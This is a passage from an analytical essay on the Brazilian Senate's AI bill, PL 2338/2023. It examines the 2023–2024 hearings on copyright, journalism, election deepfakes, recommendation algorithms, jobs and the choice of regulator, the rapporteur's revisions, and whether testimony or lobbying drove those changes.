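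That last argument is the strongest, and it also explains why Google might leave out Brazilian material. A collective licence would remove much of the uncertainty, because a developer could pay one organisation a known fee, as radio stations do for music. But the payments might disappoint artists. A fund that divided R$1 billion evenly among a trillion items would pay one real to someone who owned a thousand of them. A useful scheme would need a formula that favoured some works over others, and the speakers did not propose one.

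The analogies on both sides were weaker. A person who learns from songs cannot produce thousands of new ones in a day, so human learning is a poor guide to the effect on musicians. The comparison with petrol is weak because burning petrol uses it up, while training a system on a book leaves the book intact. Payment for training would compensate an author for a lost fee, but not necessarily for work lost to the system's output, a loss that matters more to a dubbing actor.

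Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, answered Luna directly. He found it odd that companies could not identify who created the works they mined when they advertised software that processed everything in 30 seconds. His joke was only a partial answer, because software may find where a passage came from but cannot identify an owner whom nobody has recorded.

Rafael de Paula Souza, founder of the chatbot company Ubots, suggested moving the question out of the bill and into a separate debate on copyright law. He and Frejat wanted very different results, but both thought copyright needed specialist treatment. The dispute continued after the hearings, and on 3 December industry groups sent senators Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024).

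Google was the only large technology company with its own witness at this hearing, the 2 July hearing or the hearing on elections and journalism. Otherwise, associations presented the industry's case, as Brasscom and Abranet had in 2023. Assespro, a federation with about 3,000 associated IT companies, and Conexis, which represents telephone operators, testified on 2 July, and camara-e.net testified on 3 July. But the witness lists understate the large companies' access. Eduardo Gomes said on 3 July that the big technology companies had contributed to the commission's work along with everybody else.

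### Who pays for the news?

Newspapers had made much the same complaint eight months before the artists did. In Senado Federal's *12ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), Marcelo Rech, president of the National Association of Newspapers, said developers had taken journalists' work without permission or payment. He estimated that ChatGPT drew on about 250 billion pages, a third of them from professional journalism. He said nobody knew exactly where the material came from, so the one-third figure can only be a rough guess. His wider argument was that secrecy prevents publishers from proving what a company used, and it does not depend on that figure.

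Rech said copyright owners in the United States and Europe were starting to sue. Luna later listed the United States, Singapore, Israel and Japan as countries that had allowed training on any publicly available information, but the lawsuits make the United States a doubtful example.

Rech also cited NewsGuard, an organisation that had found 150 supposed news sites by June 2023. The sites' operators used software to rewrite other outlets' articles and collected the advertising revenue.

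In July 2024 Romeu added that chatbots could use news sites' reporting while keeping readers from visiting those sites. Developers would decide which publishers to license content from, and the others might become invisible. A right to payment could therefore help a national newspaper and leave a small local one worse off, unless publishers negotiated together.

The federal government sided with the publishers. João Brant, the Presidency's secretary for digital policy, agreed with Rech in 2023 that the bill's copyright provisions could damage the finances of journalism. His colleague Samara Castro told the July 2024 hearing that professional content producers deserved payment in proportion to their contribution, but she did not say how that contribution would be measured.

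Luciana Moherdaui, a journalism researcher at the University of São Paulo, was more concerned about reporters using AI. She had spent a semester with architecture students who alternated between theory classes and ChatGPT and then wrote articles. Their articles were all alike and contained information that could not be checked. She advised against using such tools to report or write news, but saw no harm in using AI to search a news organisation's own database. One class using the free version of one program is weak evidence, but little evidence is needed to justify her advice to check everything.

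### Labels and election fakes

The October 2023 witnesses expected AI to matter in the 2024 municipal elections. Celina Bottino of ITS Rio explained an early method of making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings. One neural network creates an image, another detects flaws, and the first corrects them. These steps repeat until the fake is convincing.

Tainá Aguiar Junquilho, a law professor at the Brasília institute IDP, noted that the bill contained nothing on generative AI, because the technology had reached the public a week before the jurists delivered their report. She asked for a seal to identify AI-generated content. Rech wanted a certificate of origin, like the ingredient list on packaged food. Moherdaui pointed to an American executive order, issued the previous day, that recommended watermarks without requiring them. She doubted that watermarks would do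 enough in elections, because an official campaign might comply while its supporters and influencers did not. Bottino warned that people could also remove them.

Renata Mielli, coordinator of the Internet Steering Committee, thought a "made with AI" label would give voters too little information. She wanted them to know who had made a message, why, and who was distributing it. This is a better test for election material than whether AI was used. Diogo Rais of Instituto Liberdade Digital described South Korean candidates who used AI avatars to talk to voters, which could be helpful if voters knew they were talking to an avatar. A label based only on the technology would flag those avatars but miss an ordinary edited video, which could do more damage.

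Labels may not restore trust in genuine material either. Romeu warned that realistic fakes make people doubt everything, including authentic reporting.

Pontes, who chaired the hearing, worried about how to separate falsehood from opinion or new knowledge, and gave the example of Giordano Bruno, whom the authorities burned for his ideas about the universe. He proposed letting people use any name online as long as their account was linked to their taxpayer number. That would meet part of Mielli's demand, but would take some protection away from whistleblowers and others who need anonymity. Rais answered Pontes's concern about falsehood by suggesting that the law should deal with misleading content that could cause harm, and leave the question of truth itself to ethics.

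Brant gave the most concrete list of election rules. Candidates would have to label AI-generated messages, and could not use AI to defame rivals or confuse people about how to vote. The rules would also forbid dangerous deepfakes of candidates saying or doing things they never had. But he thought most of this belonged in electoral law. Moherdaui was less sure the subject could be divided so neatly.

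The witnesses disagreed about how much AI had influenced elections. Junquilho cited an MIT study as showing that the algorithms of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, were 70% effective at influencing behaviour and votes. That figure means little without a baseline, and it is not the share of voters who changed their minds. Dora Kaufman of the Catholic University of São Paulo recommended *Network Propaganda*, a 2018 book by Yochai Benkler and others, which she said had found practically no such influence on the 2016 American election. She knew of no election whose result AI had significantly changed, but she still wanted the electoral court to prepare. That seems right, since the tools were improving quickly and past elections were a poor guide.

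### What platforms recommend

Mielli argued that recommendation systems that send voters only messages they already agree with are bad for democracy, because people also need to see opposing views. Brant said that algorithms platforms design to maximise engagement had undone much of what professional journalism had built since the Second World War. He wanted a separate social-media bill, PL 2630, to take precedence on this subject. The government also supported a duty for platforms to guard against the spread of illegal content.

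Romeu preferred to act through the AI bill. He said news sites got about two-thirds of their traffic from search engines and social networks, whose owners therefore had great power over what people read. He welcomed Article 14 of the June text, under which recommending content could count as high-risk if a provider did it on a large scale, mostly automatically, and to maximise the time people spent on its service.

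Luna replied the next day that this put recommendations for films, songs and books in the same category as critical infrastructure. He wanted the law to account for a system's benefits as well as its risks. His objection had some merit, because the conditions Romeu quoted would probably exclude a small online bookshop but not a large music service. A narrower clause on news and political content would have answered it without giving up Romeu's main aim. Counting benefits is harder than Luna suggested, because often the viewer enjoys the video while the wider public suffers from the disinformation.

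Eduardo Gomes said on 2 July that the text could not mix AI regulation with elections or freedom of expression. That was hard to reconcile with Article 14 of his own draft, which Romeu praised the same afternoon for protecting the democratic process.

### Jobs: retraining or replacement?

Carlos Coninck Júnior, a lawyer for the trade-union federation CUT, feared both mass job losses and algorithms that make decisions about workers. He supported the June text but told the 2 July hearing that its guidelines on job losses, training and collective agreements were too weak.

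Coninck asked senators to adopt all of Senator Fabiano Contarato's Amendment 53, which the rapporteur had accepted only in part. The amendment would make all the bodies in the SIA, the proposed national system of AI regulators, responsible for rules to protect work, not just one council. It would also replace a vague commitment to collective bargaining with active support for union participation. Companies and the state would have to help existing workers gain new skills, so that employers did not replace them in large numbers. He argued that people without jobs cannot buy things, so AI that destroys jobs also damages the economy.

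Employers gave a more optimistic account. Souza, whose company Ubots employed more than 80 people, said that in almost eight years he had not heard of any dismissals because of its technology. He remembered a literature graduate who cried at a job interview in 2019 because she had discovered a field of technology that she could work in. The new jobs were real, but Souza's evidence about existing jobs was weak. A client could cut call-centre jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing staff who left, and he would not necessarily hear about it.

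Ivo Mósca of the banking federation Febraban said 96% of banks used AI. He said building a new credit model now took minutes instead of weeks, and customers could get some answers in minutes instead of two to five working days. He presented this as a benefit to customers and did not mention the employees who had done the work before.

When technology companies talked about training, they mostly meant training specialists. Jean Paul Neumann of Assespro said impact assessments would require skills that many firms lacked, and warned that regulation could drive talent abroad. Cristian Rocha, head of the health startup Munai, supported regulation but shared the worry about talent. He said that about 70% of his fellow computer-science graduates had left Brazil, and that foreign companies often hired young developers after a local firm had trained them for two or three years. Public money for research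 and startups might help keep those developers, but it would do little for the clerical worker Coninck had in mind.

Edson Amaro Júnior, a professor of medicine at the University of São Paulo, came closer to Coninck's concern. He thought it was abusive to simply tell people that their profession would disappear, and he wanted education that would let workers ask the right questions about the technology and argue for their rights.

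Eduardo Gomes told the 3 July hearing that he was very worried about labour relations. He mentioned countries that had shortened working hours and raised pay, and proposals to subsidise people with the money that machines save. But he said that senators could not settle so many questions at once and still let the bill move forward. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) endorsed the final report but regretted the resulting setbacks for workers' rights and for the protection against automation promised to workers in the Constitution.

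## Who should enforce the law, and what the commission changed

On 26 October 2023 a member of the public, Sandro Júnior of Rio Grande do Sul, asked the commission which bodies would monitor the development of AI. Eduardo Gomes read the question aloud, according to the Senado Federal transcript. The bills the commission was examining differed on this point.

### Who could supervise AI?

The lower house's older bill, PL 21/2020, left regulation to the public bodies with technical expertise in each sector. Pacheco's bill added a central authority. Pontes proposed an amendment to replace Pacheco's text with 22 articles of his own, under which the federal government would choose the authority and a new National Council on Artificial Intelligence would guide and supervise development. Under a bill by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, the medical council would regulate AI in medicine and the bar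 association would regulate its use by lawyers. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, summarised all these proposals in June 2024 in his *Parecer da Comissão Temporária sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), which also presented his substitute text.

Affonso Nina of Brasscom and Ana Cecília Oliveira of Google both preferred the existing sector regulators. This makes sense for medicine, where Anvisa already has staff who can judge a clinical trial. It works less well for job-screening software, which has no obvious regulator, or for a general model that a bank, a clinic and a school all build on. Three agencies might examine the same model and reach different conclusions. A central authority would avoid this but would have to learn about every field it supervised. A mixed system needs a rule for settling disagreements between the central authority and the sector regulators.

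Estela Aranha of the Ministry of Justice described something close to the mixed system. She said governments had mostly avoided strong regulation during the first wave of digitalisation but now saw the need for it. In her view, everyone accepted principles such as transparency, but it was hard to make them binding on the people who design and use AI, especially as courts in different countries interpret the same principle differently. She wanted a general law with mandatory guarantees, and more detailed and flexible rules for particular sectors and technologies. She also thought self-regulation was needed to supplement the law.

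The lawyer Patricia Peck wanted to start by regulating particular uses of AI. She told the same hearing that more than 21 countries had begun by regulating some part of AI, and that risks are easier to assess for smart cars or video surveillance than for AI in general. She also proposed a few duties that every system would have to meet before release. A smart car, for example, should already have the traffic code built in. Someone would still have to check compliance, and it is much clearer who would do that for cars than for chatbots.

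Marcela Mattiuzzo of Ibrac thought Brazil first needed to work out its national AI strategy, which still needed a lot of work. Canada had begun discussing its strategy in 2017, and the European Union had had a coordinated plan since 2018. If the Senate wanted detailed rules, she said, they should fit the country's broader aims. A regulator, too, could hardly balance safety against industrial policy without knowing what that policy was.

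The data protection authority, the ANPD, was an obvious candidate for the central role in enforcing the law, and it had two witnesses in the first round. The Senado Federal result sheet for 19 October 2023 lists Lucas Borges de Carvalho, a project manager there, at the hearing on legal and technical basics. Miriam Wimmer appeared five days later at the hearing on regulation and enforcement. A witness from the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, a research unit of the science ministry (MCTI), appeared in the session on universities and research institutes rather than the one on regulation and enforcement. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 18ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) lists Edilene Lôbo, a judge of the electoral court, as invited to the second-round hearing on 2 July but absent.

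The commission devoted a hearing to self-regulation on 4 September 2024. Participants included the industry lawyer Christina Aires and Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington-based group that represents technology companies. In July, Fábio Azevedo had told senators about companies that refused to negotiate with dubbing actors, which gave the senators a reason to doubt voluntary codes.

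### What changed in June 2024

By the September hearing, the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, had already strengthened self-regulation in his text. He kept the original bill's combination of individual rights and risk categories, along with its impact assessments and penalties. The table shows the main changes, the 2023 testimony relevant to each, and the reason he gave.

| Subject | Original bill | June 2024 text | Testimony from 2023 | Rapporteur's reason |
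|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Central authority, with a role for sector regulators | The SIA, with explicit powers for sector regulators | Nina wanted existing agencies to regulate | Strengthen sector regulators and coordinate them with the central authority |
| Liability | Strict for high-risk and excessive-risk systems, presumed fault for others | General rules of the civil and consumer codes | Adriana Rollo of I2AI said existing law was enough | The codes had proved adequate |
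| Biometric identification | Broad high-risk category | Far fewer systems listed | Fernanda Rodrigues of Iris wanted bans on some uses | Widespread use had shown little potential for serious harm |
| Work | No separate section | New section on protecting workers | Members of the public asked about job losses | Older amendments by two senators |
| General-purpose AI | No separate section | Specific rules | Carlos Affonso de Souza of Abranet asked for more thought about model builders | Alignment with other countries |
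| AI-generated content | No labelling rule | Compulsory identifying marks | Tainá Junquilho and Marcelo Rech wanted labels or certificates | An amendment by Senator Vanderlan Cardoso |
| Self-regulation | Codes of good practice | Stronger encouragement | Aranha supported it as an addition to law | Better governance throughout a system's life |

The National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA) was a compromise that gave the sector regulators a larger role than the original bill had. This partly met what Brasscom and Google wanted, though Google testified later. The SIA also kept a central authority, so recruitment software would still have a regulator.

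The new liability rule was a clear defeat for the jurists' design. Eduardo Gomes argued that much of AI was already part of everyday life and that experience had shown the two codes to be adequate. His argument is reasonable for spam filters and spelling checkers, two of his own examples of trivial uses. It is less convincing for recruitment systems, because rejected applicants may not count as consumers.

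His reason for shortening the biometric list has a similar weakness. Millions of people can unlock their phones without harm, but that is little evidence that a police camera won't lead to the arrest of the wrong person. The text dated 18 June did at least still prohibit some real-time identification in public places.

Eduardo Gomes was more persuasive about human supervision. He rejected an older amendment that would have limited every AI system to aiding human decisions, because some systems, such as those that protect electrical equipment, have to act faster than a person can react. Others, like the automatic settings on a camera, exist to give non-experts an ability they lack. Luciano de Araújo and Ana Carla Bliacheriene, both of the University of São Paulo, had also warned senators against relying too much on human review, though with different examples.

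Pontes requested half the hearings, but the rapporteur accepted only the principles from his 22-article bill. The rapporteur also declined to raise penalties for defamation that uses AI-generated material, because he thought criminal law did not belong in the commission's text.

### Viana's amendments and the delay

Carlos Viana, the commission's president, proposed two amendments. The first would have deleted Article 18, which let the authority update the lists of high-risk and excessive-risk systems. Eduardo Gomes rejected it, writing that new uses of AI appear too often for the legislative process to keep up. The amendment also conflicted with Pontes's idea of a council to update the risk tables.

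Viana's proposal would have protected companies from sudden reclassification, which was Peck's concern in July. Its serious drawback was that Congress would have had to pass a new law every time a dangerous use appeared. That process can be slow, as Congress has been considering the current bill since 2023.

Viana's second amendment would have kept biometric identification on the high-risk list only when the state used it for criminal investigation or public security, and would have removed credit scoring from the list. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, partly accepted the first change. He rejected the second, arguing that credit scoring systems "undeniably" had important consequences for people.

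The refusal apparently did not last. On 2 July Guedes asked senators to restore credit scoring to the high-risk list, which implies that the 18 June text had left it out. Viana had therefore got the change within weeks of the refusal. The commission held no hearing in between. The full Senate held its debate on 11 June, so public argument could have played some part, but private negotiation seems at least as likely.

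Viana postponed the vote on 9 July without setting a new date, Congresso em Foco reported. The commission then held one hearing in almost five months. Most of the bargaining over the text took place elsewhere.

### The December text and the votes

Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, presented a new version on 28 November. Congresso em Foco attributed the earlier delays to a deadlock with business and the big technology companies, which feared excessive regulation. Gomes responded with a simplified regime meant to encourage innovation and experimentation. He also changed provisions that would have raised companies' costs, and focused the governance duties on high-risk systems. These changes addressed some of the complaints startups had made in July about duties on harmless products.

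Senators found it harder to agree on responsibility for online content. The commission was due to vote on 3 December, but government and opposition senators each objected to part of the report, and the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, gave them 48 hours to respond. Congresso em Foco reported the new date as 5 December. The news site Brasil de Fato described a dispute over passages that required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. Gomes removed some passages, and the two sides reached a deal.

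The final list of high-risk uses left out the algorithms that choose what people see on social networks. Google and the business association camara-e.net had wanted this outcome, while Artur Romeu of Reporters Without Borders had opposed it. Workers also lost some protection, a change that Data Privacy Brasil regretted.

The duty to pay copyright holders, however, survived the industry groups' late campaign against it. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) describes a bill that would require AI developers to pay rights holders.

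The commission approved the text on 5 December 2024 by symbolic vote, a procedure for agreed texts in which senators do not record individual votes. The full Senate agreed the same day to treat the bill as urgent and passed it on 10 December (Brasil de Fato, 2024).

The bill has moved slowly since then. The Senate sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). That May, the Chamber set up a special commission with Luísa Canziani as president and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur (Congresso em Foco, 2025). The commission held twelve public hearings of its own between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

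The choice of regulator was still unsettled when the president sent Congress a separate bill to create the SIA on 8 December 2025. The bill was probably separate because the Constitution allows only the president to introduce bills that create executive bodies. *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025), from IAB Nacional, the institute of Brazilian lawyers, describes the system as led by the ANPD, which had since become a regulatory agency.

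In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote because Ribeiro had not finished his report. Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). If the deputies amend the bill, it must return to the senators. By July the vote had been postponed until after the national elections in October. Meanwhile, companies had to meet the electoral court's strict AI requirements, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). It was still in the Chamber on 5 November.

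### Did the hearings change the text?

In her dissertation, Ana Luíza Gomes credits the hearings with producing amendments and new bills, but several of the amendments she cites came from senators who had left office before the first hearing. Rose de Freitas and Jean Paul Prates, for example, were out of the Senate by early 2023. Their proposals are among 17 amendments to PL 872/2021, an older AI bill that the commission inherited. The rapporteur used some of these amendments in June 2024, but the hearings in October 2023 cannot have prompted them.

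The hearings could have influenced only some of the new bills. A proposal on AI images of dead people dates from mid-2023, also before the hearings. Four others date from 2024 and were before the commission when Eduardo Gomes wrote his June report, so the first ten hearings could have influenced them. Two of these concern deceptive advertising and defamation with manipulated images, which fits the testimony on deepfakes, but deepfakes were also widely covered in the news. A third, by Senator Marcos do Val, would protect people against unsafe systems, discrimination and abusive data practices, and give them information and a human alternative. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* lists the same five protections in the same order, and is a much likelier source than any witness.

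Senators also proposed far more amendments after the rapporteur published his report in June. The report lists six to Pacheco's bill, while a Senado Federal record numbers the rapporteur's later substitute as amendment 199, so roughly 190 arrived after the report. The July hearings may have inspired some of them, but senators also had a detailed text to amend by then. The clearest link between a witness and a numbered amendment is the testimony of Carlos Coninck Júnior of CUT, who defended Amendment 53 on 2 July, but the rapporteur had already accepted part of it.

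Testimony can match a change in the bill without having caused it. Good evidence of influence would be a rapporteur crediting a witness, distinctive wording from a speech reappearing in an article of the bill, or a dated draft that changes just after a hearing. In his June explanation, Eduardo Gomes attributed his changes to amendments, other bills, foreign practice or his own judgement, and did not credit a hearing with any particular one. In July, Wagner Meira Júnior thanked him for separating research from commercial use, which suggests that academics had asked for this, though not necessarily in a hearing.

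The artists testified in July, when the copyright chapter already existed, so they may have helped to keep it but did not create it. The same is true of CUT and the section on work. Rech had complained about unpaid use of journalism in October 2023 and could have influenced the copyright chapter, but others were making the same case.

Private lobbying explains several changes at least as well. In June Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, thanked 31 organisations by name for contributing to the text. Roughly half were business associations, including Brasscom, the banking federation Febraban, and Zetta, which represents digital finance companies. He also thanked record companies and film studios, before any artist had testified, and ITI, almost three months before Lang appeared. Businesses were not the only ones with access outside the hearings, since the list also included digital-rights, consumer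 and children's groups, and Gomes separately thanked the federal government and its ministries.

The later changes support the same conclusion. The provisions that cost companies money became weaker after months of resistance from business, and parties struck a deal that changed the passages on disinformation. Ministries were bargaining as well as companies, and an openly partisan article in Brasil de Fato accused the government of helping to dismantle the bill it had once wanted to strengthen.

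Business did not get everything it wanted. It failed to remove the duty to pay copyright owners, which cultural organisations had lobbied for, and the commission kept a central regulator. The effects of lobbying and testimony are also hard to separate when the same organisations did both. The liability rule is probably the change most likely to reflect a hearing's influence, because Rollo argued in detail for relying on existing law eight months before the rapporteur adopted that solution. But a business association could have made the same argument in a written submission.
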